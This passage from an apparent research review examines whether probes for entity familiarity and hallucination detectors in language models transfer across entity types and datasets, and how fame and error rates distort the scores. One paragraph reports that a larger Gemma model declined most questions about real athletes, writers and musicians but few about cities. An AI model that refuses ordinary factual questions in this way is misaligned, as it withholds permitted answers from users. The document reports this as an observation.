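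Name length is unlikely to explain the poor transfer from cities to writers. Transfer was worst in the two larger models, which split names into tokens differently from the two smaller ones. With the larger models' tokenizer, the number of tokens in a name separates famous from invented cities no better than chance (0.494).

### Fame, invention and the look of a name

The obscure names help to separate the effects of fame, existence and odd-looking names. For athletes, the range across the four models was:

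| Comparison | Probe | Number of tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.990 to 1.000 | 0.61 to 0.68 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.819 to 0.913 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

The famous and obscure athletes are all real people with Polish names, so made-up names can't explain the near-perfect separation between the two groups. The separation is consistent with a difference in familiarity.

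If the activations reflected only familiarity, obscure and invented athletes should be hard to tell apart, because the models store little or no information about either. The probes still separated them fairly well. Brzezinka interprets this as an upper limit on how much the look of the names contributes. The models might also store a little information about some of the obscure athletes, or the names might have appeared in the training data.

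The follow-up tested more thoroughly whether spelling alone can distinguish real names from invented ones, using 1,200 real and 240 invented entities of the same four types. A classifier given only short sequences of letters from each name reached an AUROC of up to 0.786. Probes on the activations of four models, each from a different family, scored between 0.859 and 0.934. The probes therefore detected more than spelling, but spelling alone could account for a good part of their success.

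The transfer matrix covers only famous and invented names. The invented athletes, writers and musicians all have a made-up Polish first name and surname, so a probe that detects unnatural personal names could transfer well between these types. That explanation is less plausible for transfer from writers to cities, since place names look quite different. A better test would train a probe on famous and obscure athletes and test it on famous and obscure cities, with no invented names.

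### Activity in neurons and attention heads

Brzezinka also tried two measures that don't require training a probe. They capture how widely activity in an MLP layer is spread over its neurons. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

If one neuron accounts for all the activity, the IPR is 1. If four neurons contribute equally, it is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. So 1/IPR is roughly the number of active neurons. The other measure is the entropy of the shares, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when activity is more spread out.

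For each type and model, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.946 to 1.000. Neither measure has trained weights that could be fitted to features specific to athletes or cities, so this supports the idea that familiarity has similar effects on all four types. But Brzezinka used the labels to choose the layer and the measure, and the best choice varied. Anyone applying these measures to a new type would have to choose both without knowing which layer works best for it.

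The attention heads showed less overlap between types. For each head, Brzezinka measured how evenly it spreads its attention at the end of the prompt and how well this separates famous from invented names. Each model has between 384 and 1,600 heads, but only one or two heads per model were among the best 20 for all four types. The average correlation between the head rankings for different types was 0.27 in the smallest model and 0.56 in the largest.

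A detector can therefore transfer between entity types even when the individual heads that best reveal familiarity differ. The types could still share a small circuit whose effects spread to many heads in later layers. Brzezinka didn't intervene on the heads, so the results don't show which of them the models use.

### The same names in Gemma-4

Brzezinka repeated the experiment with the two Gemma-4 models, which aren't specialised in Polish. The averages over the four types were lower than for Bielik:

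| Measure | Gemma-4 E4B | Gemma-4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, famous and invented | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Probe, famous and obscure | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Probe transfer to another type | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The Gemma models probably learned little about some of the "famous" names. The smaller model gave consistently correct answers about only 3 of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger model did so for 7. Labelling a Polish ski jumper as famous gives the probe a misleading example if the model learned little about him. In line with this, the training-free measures worked better on cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00) than on athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87), whose fame is more limited to Poland.

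Brzezinka attributes the weaker transfer to the weak signal for people. But testing a probe on a different entity type from the one it was trained on also lowered its score more in Gemma than in Bielik. The loss was about 0.11 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.14 in the larger one, compared with about 0.07 in the two larger Bielik models. Misleading labels could also explain some of this, since they make it harder for a probe to find a direction that works across entity types. A fairer replication would choose the famous names separately for each model, based on which people it can answer questions about.

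The larger Gemma model also behaves differently for people and places. In the follow-up, it declined 58% of questions about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Familiarity is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Brzezinka considers it a special caution about biographies, much like what Ferrando and colleagues saw in an older Gemma model, which refused nearly all questions about players. A familiarity detector might therefore transfer from writers to cities even in a model that acts on familiarity only when the question is about a person.

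### Familiar names and wrong answers

Even when a model has learned about Robert Lewandowski, it can falsely describe him as a world champion. Brzezinka examined such errors only for athletes. Each model answered the question about each of 42 famous athletes five times, and another language model judged the answers. Under a strict standard, the 1.5B, 4.5B, 7B and 11B models got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes, respectively. Under a more lenient standard, which tolerated omissions and cut-off sentences, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

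The familiarity signal was already close to perfect in the smallest model, so it can't explain why the larger models answered so much better. Of the 2,520 answers the models gave about all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, only two were refusals and one was hedged. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but the larger Gemma model often declined to answer when given the same prompt.

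Brzezinka then trained probes to separate famous athletes that a model described correctly from those it got wrong. Among the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, AUROC ranged from 0.584 to 0.929. The highest score came from the 11B model, with only nine athletes in the smaller group, and the lowest from the 1.5B model, although its groups were almost equal in size. With just 42 athletes and a choice of layers, some high scores would occur by chance, so the experiment is too small to show whether a probe can read correctness.

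Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times, predicted errors better than the probes did. It scored between 0.78 and 0.87 in the three larger models. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes were tested within the famous group, while these scores cover all 126 athletes, including obscure and invented ones. The models are almost always wrong about those, so a method can score well just by spotting unfamiliar athletes.

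Familiarity does help predict errors when the entities differ more in fame. The follow-up pooled real entities of all four types, from very famous to very obscure, and tested how well the familiarity probe's ranking picked out the entities that a model mostly got wrong. The probe scored 0.76 for Bielik 11B and 0.72 for PLLuM 12B, another model adapted to Polish. It scored 0.91 for the multilingual model Qwen3-14B, but that model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 entities.

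Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, found a similar relationship with a probe that predicts what share of questions about an entity a model will answer correctly. They used 3,472 entities with about five questions each. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with at most 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. A probe can therefore roughly estimate a model's accuracy on questions about an entity, even if it can't predict which answers will be wrong.

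### Types other than people and cities

Gottesman and Geva put every name into the same sentence, "This document describes", which avoids asking different questions about different types. But they split their entities into training and test sets at random, so each type could appear in both. They also used the probe to predict the accuracy of biographies written by the model, and its predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the measured accuracy. The biographies are all about people, so this tests transfer to a new task rather than to a new entity type.

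*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) includes companies and products. Srinivas and colleagues trained probes to distinguish real from invented names in Pythia models. Because Pythia's training text is public, they could check how often samples of the names occurred in it. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was generally above 0.9. However, they trained a separate probe for each relation. This extended same-type testing to more entity types, but they did not test a probe trained on companies on people or products.

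Brzezinka's matrix is the most direct evidence here on whether familiarity transfers. It comes from a single-author preprint, but the code and data are public, so others can check it. Each score is based on 84 names. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest transfer score, 0.637, is about 0.52 to 0.76. The gap between 0.82 and 0.999 in the test with a shared question is too large to be due to the choice of test names alone, but small differences between models could be.

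The choice of types also favours high averages. Three of the four types are people, so half of the 12 transfers are between people with different occupations. A matrix of athletes, cities, drugs and laws would have no such pairs, and its average could be much lower even if the models worked the same way. Writers and cities are the only pair of clearly different types that Brzezinka tested with matched wording, and neither type is abstract or technical.

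The question "What do you know about ...?" would suit many other types of entity. A researcher could use it to compare aspirin with a rarely prescribed drug, or entropy with an obscure term such as "usufruct", and then apply the probe trained on writers. For technical terms, the researcher would also need to compare the probe with a simple measure of word frequency.

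## Detectors of wrong answers tested across datasets and subject areas

Brzezinka's familiarity probes worked almost perfectly when he moved them from writers to cities and kept the question the same. Tests of wrong-answer detectors usually change more than the kind of entity. Researchers train a detector on one dataset, such as trivia questions, and test it on another, such as legal cases or medical advice, so the task, the form of the answer and how often the model is wrong also change.

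If a detector fails on a new dataset, the change of entities is only one possible cause. Success is more informative, because the detector worked despite all the changes. But success is evidence of generalisation across entity types only if the new dataset contains types that were missing from the training data. Most datasets contain many people, places and dates, so it is often unclear whether the new one does.

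### Hallucinated entities in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to catch errors while a model writes a long reply. They asked models for answers with many specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in each reply, searched the web for them, and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels count as hallucinated. A real name also counts as hallucinated if it is wrong in its sentence.

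"Entity" therefore has a broader meaning here than in the studies of recall. In a sentence giving LeBron James's year of birth, both James and the year would count as entities, although James is the subject and the year is the attribute. A random sample of 50 labelled spans includes "1948", "43.5 meters" and "15 patients".

The labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the entities left unchanged.

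The probe reads the activation at each token, in a layer about 95% of the way through the model. A span's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, since in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. In a stronger version, the LoRA probe, the researchers also train small additions to the model's own weights. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B, with semantic entropy for comparison:

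| Test set | Replies | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | Worked solutions to maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included LongFact and TriviaQA questions, but nothing from HealthBench or MATH. The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact. However, the training prompts also covered medicine, so this result shows transfer to new medical questions rather than to a new field.

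The MATH result is more surprising, because the solutions contain no names or dates to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. Length might also contribute, because they score a solution by its highest-scoring token. A longer solution therefore has more chances of a high score, and harder problems probably need longer solutions. Comparing right and wrong solutions of equal length would show how much length matters.

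Answer length also made a difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers. When both were tested on long answers, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, which removes borderline cases.

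Obeso and colleagues compared entity categories by running a standard tagging program on the replies of Llama-3.1-8B. Dates, people and organisations were the most common. Both probes had broadly similar AUROCs across the categories with at least 200 spans, which suggests that the probes aren't much worse on, say, organisations than on people. But the comparison doesn't test whether the probes transfer to new categories, because Obeso and colleagues never left a category out of the training data.

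The tagger also has no label for species, drugs or scientific concepts, because it uses the OntoNotes scheme. The sample of labelled spans includes "HMG-CoA reductase" (an enzyme) and "Koch's postulates", so the data do include such entities, but the breakdown can't show how well the probes work on them. The replies also tend to be about well-known subjects. The biography prompts ask about notable people, and the legal prompts use landmark cases because models often declined to answer questions about less famous ones.

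Some errors can't be assigned to a single entity. One labelled span is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Both the Senate and Jackson are real, so any error lies in how the phrase connects them. A detector of unfamiliar names could easily miss such errors. Claude tended to mark the whole phrase in these cases, which seem to be a minority, since the median span has 5 tokens and 90% have at most 13.

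### "Hallucination neurons" in six domains

Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. They found these neurons using trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the same neurons predict hallucination in other domains, using six datasets and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

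They gave each neuron the score

c = a × ‖w‖

where a is its activation and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. A neuron scores high if it is very active and has a large effect on the residual stream. They then trained a classifier to separate wrong answers from right ones using these scores, with a penalty that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the hallucination neurons for that dataset.

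The average AUROC was 0.783 on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. All five models showed a drop, ranging from 0.16 to 0.29. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, and that a detector needs separate calibration for each domain. But the datasets also differ in task and answer format:

| Domain | Task | Answer format | Trained on this domain | Trained on another domain (mean) |
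|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Trivia questions | Free text | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Legal | Identifying a court's holding | Five choices | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Financial | Judging the sentiment of a sentence | Three classes | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | School science questions | Four choices | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Moral | Judging an action | Two classes | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Finding vulnerable code | Two classes | 0.585 | 0.515 |

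In this study, any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A model hardly needs to recall facts about a company to judge whether a sentence about it sounds positive or negative. Moving a classifier from trivia to finance therefore changes the kind of knowledge, the task and the answer format at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

The best transfers were from legal to science (0.698) and from science to legal (0.722). In Qwen2.5-3B, the legal classifier scored 0.660 on science, and the science classifier scored almost the same, 0.662. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields involve structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, which explains the result at least as well. Transfer between moral and code, the two datasets with two classes, was poor (0.530 and 0.508), so a shared format isn't always enough. However,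 the code classifiers barely worked even on code, so they had little to transfer.

The evaluation setup can affect which neurons are selected. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked Phi-3.5-mini to think step by step, the number of neurons selected for the trivia questions rose from 71 to 171, although the questions were the same. This weakens their argument that, because the neurons differ between domains, the setup alone can't explain their result. The selection also varies by chance. Retraining a classifier on the same data with another random seed gave sets of neurons with an average overlap of 0.467 (the shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). For two sets of 100, that means about 64 neurons in common.

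Some classifiers did much worse than chance on a new domain. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the code classifier had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as neurons that predict errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. There is a simpler possibility, which is that the classifier partly detects which answer the model is about to give. For a detector that only says yes or no,

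AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged)

Suppose that 80% of a model's wrong answers about code are "yes", compared with 40% of its right ones. A detector that flags every "yes" scores 0.70. If 30% of the wrong answers about moral judgements are "yes", compared with 70% of the right ones, the same detector scores 0.30 there. In both subjects it detects only which answer the model gave, not whether that answer is wrong. Counting the errors for each possible answer would show whether this happened.

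The average drop is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but the scores for single pairs of domains are not very reliable, since the test sets contain only 26 to 264 answers. On the 26 moral judgements for Llama-3.1-8B, the trivia classifier scored 0.876, higher than the 0.805 scored by the classifier trained on moral judgements. For the same model on financial sentiment, Vaddi and Vaddi report a within-domain AUROC of 0.890 in their main results and 0.662 in their robustness analysis.

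Vaddi and Vaddi also tried switching off the selected neurons in three of the models. The error rate changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons may therefore help detect errors without doing much to cause them.

### Near-random transfer and a moderate loss

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reached an even more negative conclusion in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They mainly used RAGTruth, a dataset whose three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. In all three, the model works from material in the prompt, and a hallucination is a claim that the material doesn't support. These errors therefore differ from failures of factual recall.

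They first examined ReDeEP, a leading detector. For Llama-2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The overall score is higher than all three because the tasks have very different error rates. Judging from the reported results, 82% of the business descriptions in the test set contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

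A rule that flags every business description and nothing else therefore does well. Business descriptions make up 54% of the replies with a hallucination and 12% of those without one, so by the formula above the rule scores ½ + ½ × (0.54 − 0.12) = 0.71. Dubanowska and colleagues got the same figure when they tested this rule. They also found that a linear probe on the model's activations could identify the business descriptions perfectly. This weakens Vaddi and Vaddi's argument by showing that activations can differ between datasets just because the tasks differ.

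They then took detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a short passage. Five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The detectors also did poorly when moved between the three RAGTruth tasks. The researchers conclude that none of the methods beats chance outside its training distribution.

But most of these detectors scored only slightly above chance even on the task they were trained on, so their near-random scores on other tasks can't show whether a good detector would transfer. The researchers picked each detector's settings, such as which layer to read, by its score on the whole dataset, where recognising the task is enough to do well. With those settings, logistic regression averaged 0.58 on the task it was trained on and 0.52 on the other two. Another probe, SAPLMA, averaged 0.56 and 0.55.

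Some of the scores also seem to be based on yes-or-no verdicts rather than a ranking. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features flagged every business description, whichever task it was trained on, and its reported AUROC was exactly 0.5 each time, the value the formula gives for a detector that flags everything. The classifier may still have scored descriptions with hallucinations higher than the others and flagged them all only because its cut-off was too low for the new task, but the reported AUROC can't show this.

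Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, report much better transfer. Their probe estimates whether a model can answer a question correctly. In training, they disturb the question or the activations by increasing amounts and penalise the probe if its confidence doesn't fall. They reason that what a model knows well should be more stable than what it only partly knows.

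They trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on CoQA, which has conversations about a passage, and on PopQA, which asks short factual questions about entities. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which reaches 100 for a perfect detector:

| Model | CoQA, trained on CoQA | CoQA, trained on TriviaQA | PopQA, trained on PopQA | PopQA, trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
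| Llama-2-7B | 76.1 | 71.5 | 63.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.3 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 89.0 | 73.1 | 64.0 | 48.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 66.0 | 47.8 | 61.2 | 39.7 |

Luan and colleagues describe the losses as a modest 5 to 16 points. That range fits the first three models, but Falcon-7B lost 18 and 21 points, and the average over all eight comparisons is 14. They don't include an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on the other datasets, so it is unclear whether the stability training helped with transfer.

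A loss in AUPRC can't be compared directly with a loss in AUROC. A random detector has an AUPRC roughly equal to the percentage of positive cases, whereas its AUROC is always about 50%. Suppose a probe's AUPRC drops from 85% to 75%. If 20% of cases are positive, the probe has lost 10 of its 65 points above chance, or 15%. If 70% are positive, it has lost 10 of 15 points, or 67%.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Luan and colleagues began with detectors that worked fairly well and found that they kept much of their performance on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues mostly tested transfer with detectors that were already close to chance on individual tasks. The two teams also used different tasks, labels and metrics. Of the new test sets, PopQA is the closest to the experiments on factual recall, but the probes lost about as much performance there as on CoQA, where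 the model answers from a passage. So switching to reading from a passage was apparently no harder for the probes than switching to other factual questions.

### How error rates distort the scores

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how far error rates can differ. Cherif tested six detectors on four small models' answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. Some of the detectors compare several answers to the same question, for example, and one asks the model to rate its own answer. None is a probe, but unequal error rates cause the same problems for probes.

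On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, 93% of the answers were wrong. This was the highest error rate, 37 times the lowest, so the lowest, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, must have been about 2.5%, or 5 wrong answers out of 200. AUROC is defined only when there is at least one right and one wrong answer, and it was undefined for 18 of the 72 combinations of detector, model and dataset. With six detectors, this means that three of the four models got every ARC-Challenge question right, and all five errors came from the fourth, SmolLM2.

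The detector that compares repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.932 on ARC-Challenge with all models pooled, but only 0.778 on SmolLM2 alone. The pooled AUROC is probably higher because the detector could do well just by giving SmolLM2's answers higher scores than the other models' answers, much as the simple rule did well on RAGTruth by flagging one task. Both AUROCs are also based on only five errors, so moving one error from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower either by 0.2.

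Within a single dataset, the error rate doesn't change the expected AUROC, but it does change other measures. Suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of right ones, which is close to what the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues achieve on long answers. With the two error rates from Cherif's study, it would have these results:

| | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
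| Wrong answers | 93% | 2.5% |
| AUPRC of a random detector of wrong answers | about 93 | about 2.5 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 99% | 15% |

The detector separates right from wrong answers equally well on both datasets, yet it looks excellent on one and nearly useless on the other. Training on a dataset with many errors can also shift the cut-off. A probe trained where 93% of answers are wrong would learn to flag almost every answer as wrong, even on a dataset where nearly every answer is right.

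Studies also label domains inconsistently. Cherif uses ARC-Challenge to represent commonsense, while Vaddi and Vaddi use it to represent science. A drop in performance between "science" and another domain may therefore depend on which dataset the researcher chose.

### Why familiarity transfers better

Detecting whether a name is familiar to a model is probably easier than detecting whether the model's answer is correct. The recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found across players, films, cities and songs only have to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A detector of wrong answers may have to handle wrongly recalled dates, misread passages, misjudged sentiment and arithmetic errors, which may have little in common inside the model.

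The experiments on familiarity also used clearer cases than a typical set of wrong answers, which includes many that are nearly right or that the model would get right on another attempt. The names in Brzezinka's transfer matrix, for example, were either famous or invented.

The change of task probably also contributed to the drop that Vaddi and Vaddi found. If asking "what" instead of "who" was enough to weaken Brzezinka's probes, switching from trivia questions to multiple choice or code could account for a large part of the drop. Nobody has yet shown how much, and signs of error in the model may also differ between kinds of knowledge.

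The good results of Obeso and colleagues don't rule this out. They trained their probes on a mixture of fields, including law, medicine, science and history, and a probe trained on a mixture can combine several separate directions, as Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out for places. A researcher could check whether the fields share one direction by training a probe on the law questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and testing it on the biology questions. The task and format would stay the same. For entity types, a researcher could use the labelled replies that Obeso and colleagues have published to train a probe on every category except organisations, and then measure how well it detects hallucinated organisations.

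## Obscure entities and the effect of fame

A comparison between kinds of entity can mislead if the entities differ in fame, even when the task and answer format are the same. This is a risk with athletes and villages, since most villages appear in far less training text than the athletes in a typical test set.

### Matching athletes and villages

Suppose a detector predicts whether a model will answer a question about an entity correctly. It is right for 90% of entities whose Wikipedia pages get many views and for 60% of those whose pages get few, whatever their type. A researcher tests it on 100 athletes, most of them famous, and 100 villages, most of them obscure:

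| | Athletes: detector right | Villages: detector right |
|---|---|---|
| Often viewed | 72 of 80 | 9 of 10 |
| Rarely viewed | 12 of 20 | 54 of 90 |
| All | 84 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Matched sample, ten from each band | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The detector does as well on villages as on athletes in the matched samples, although it seems to be 21 points worse on villages before matching. A real effect of entity type would remain after matching. For example, if the detector were right for only 40% of rarely viewed villages, it would be right for 15 of 20 athletes and 13 of 20 villages in the matched samples.

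Page views are a popular measure of fame because anyone can look them up, whereas most companies keep their training text secret. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with the number of mentions in the public training text of the OLMo models, which has 7.4 trillion tokens. They sampled 5,000 entities of each type and kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned. The table shows how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

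| Type | All 400 | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Places | 0.83 | 0.70 | -0.02 |
| Organisations | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Art | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Products | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The first column looks reassuring, but leaving out the middle of the range inflates it. If page views ranked all of the top 200 above all of the bottom 200 and were useless within each half, the correlation would still be 0.75. Page views therefore separate famous entities from very obscure ones, but an athlete and a village with equally few views may differ a lot in how often the model has read about them. (The bottom 200 are an extreme group, so page views may work better for entities that are only fairly obscure.)

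Other measures of fame also have problems. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the probability a model gives to an entity's name correlated with page views at 0.70 on average across 22 models, but obscure people can also have probable names. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, adds a weight for each entity type because training text describes some types, such as fictional characters, more fully than others. It calculates these weights from the average question scores for each type, so matching entities on them could hide the difference between types that a transfer test is meant to detect.

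### PopQA and counts of training documents

The popularity result goes back to two studies from 2022. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 relations from Wikidata. They measured each subject's fame by its monthly page views. The largest model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters did almost as well on those 4,000, at 15%. Larger models were more accurate mainly on questions about popular subjects.

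The effect of fame also depended on the relation. Accuracy rose steadily with page views when models were asked for a film's director, but it was high at every level of fame when they were asked for an entity's country, probably because they could guess the country from the name. Models also tended to give the most common answer when a relation had few possible ones, such as red for a colour. A comparison that asks for the directors of films and the countries of villages could therefore make the villages seem better known.

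Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) rose from 25% to above 55%. To test for a causal effect, they deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters. It did much worse than the original on questions that had lost many documents.

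The two measures can differ. Isaac Newton, for example, is famous, but few documents mention him together with his mother. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number mentioning the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. So matching athletes and villages on fame isn't enough if the questions cover a well-known fact about the athletes and an obscure one about the villages. The count of documents mentioning both subject and answer is also imprecise, because only a third of those the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

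### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Both studies suggested that models hadn't memorised rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested instead whether models store such facts but fail to recall them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ran two kinds of test for each:

1. To test storage, they gave the model the original text up to the answer. For instance, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money stops just before the name of the bassist who co-founded it, Bobby Paterson. The model either continued the text or answered a question placed after it. A fact counts as stored if the model gets at least one of these two tasks right in more than half of eight attempts.
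2. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist and two, in reverse, for the band. The model has to get all four right in more than half of its attempts.

They ran the recall test with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking. The gap between rare and popular facts was mostly one of recall. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro on facts from the least viewed and most viewed fifths of pages:

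| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model both stored and directly recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%.

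The scoring rules probably exaggerate the importance of recall, because a model needs to pass only one storage task but all four recall questions. If the four results were independent, pass rates of 89% and 96% per question would produce the 63% and 85% in the table. The results are surely related, so the true difference per question is probably larger than 7 points but smaller than 21. The passage may also help a model work out an answer it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess.

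Small models more often lack the fact altogether. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined PopQA questions that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered wrongly but with high confidence. The first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen-8B, and in Mistral-7B it was outside the top 100 for about 35% of the questions. Such low ranks give little sign that the model was close to the answer, but they don't prove that the fact is missing, since a passage from Wikipedia might still lead the model to recall it.

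Most experiments on recognition features and familiarity probes have used models of about this size. If an obscure village counts as unknown in a 2-billion-parameter model, the model may have stored almost nothing about it. A much larger model may have stored facts about the same village but be unable to recall them. A detector of missing knowledge could then let through a wrong answer, because the knowledge isn't missing.

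### Training frequency and linear relations

Fame may also explain some of the differences in how a model internally handles different types of entity. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear formula could reproduce a model's answers much better for a country's largest city than for a company's chief executive. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared results of this kind with how often a subject and its attribute appeared together in the training data.

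They studied 24 factual relations and scored each by causality, the success rate of edits based on the formula. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and attribute occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the number of times the subject occurred at all. Above a certain average count, causality was consistently high, with a mean over 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
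|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds also held for earlier versions of the OLMo models, saved during training. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens tended to have high causality at that point. This makes it less likely that chief executives are harder than cities just because they are a different kind of entity.

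*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a search for the boundary conditions of linear representations. But a model can still recall facts that fall well below the threshold. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Causality for this relation was 44%, so the model must reach many of these answers in a way the formula doesn't describe. For rare entities, a method that assumes a linear relation may fail even when the model can recall the answer.

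The counts are averages for whole relations, so they don't show what happens to an obscure country in a relation whose average is high because of France and Japan. Entity type and frequency are also correlated among the 24 relations, since relations about countries tend to be common. A better test would score famous and obscure subjects separately within one relation.

Merullo and colleagues also estimated how often a term occurred in training from how well the formula worked. This could help researchers match entities by frequency when the training text is secret. An estimator fitted to OLMo-7B came within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of attributes in GPT-J, compared with 42% for one based on the model's accuracy and answer probabilities. But the estimates are too rough to match individual entities. For example, Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826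 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

### Estimating knowledge from a name

Instead of counting mentions, a researcher can match entities on how much the model seems to know about them. The probe that Gottesman and Geva trained to predict a model's accuracy on questions about an entity could serve this purpose. It averages the activations at the last token of the name over three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. From this average, z, it calculates

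predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

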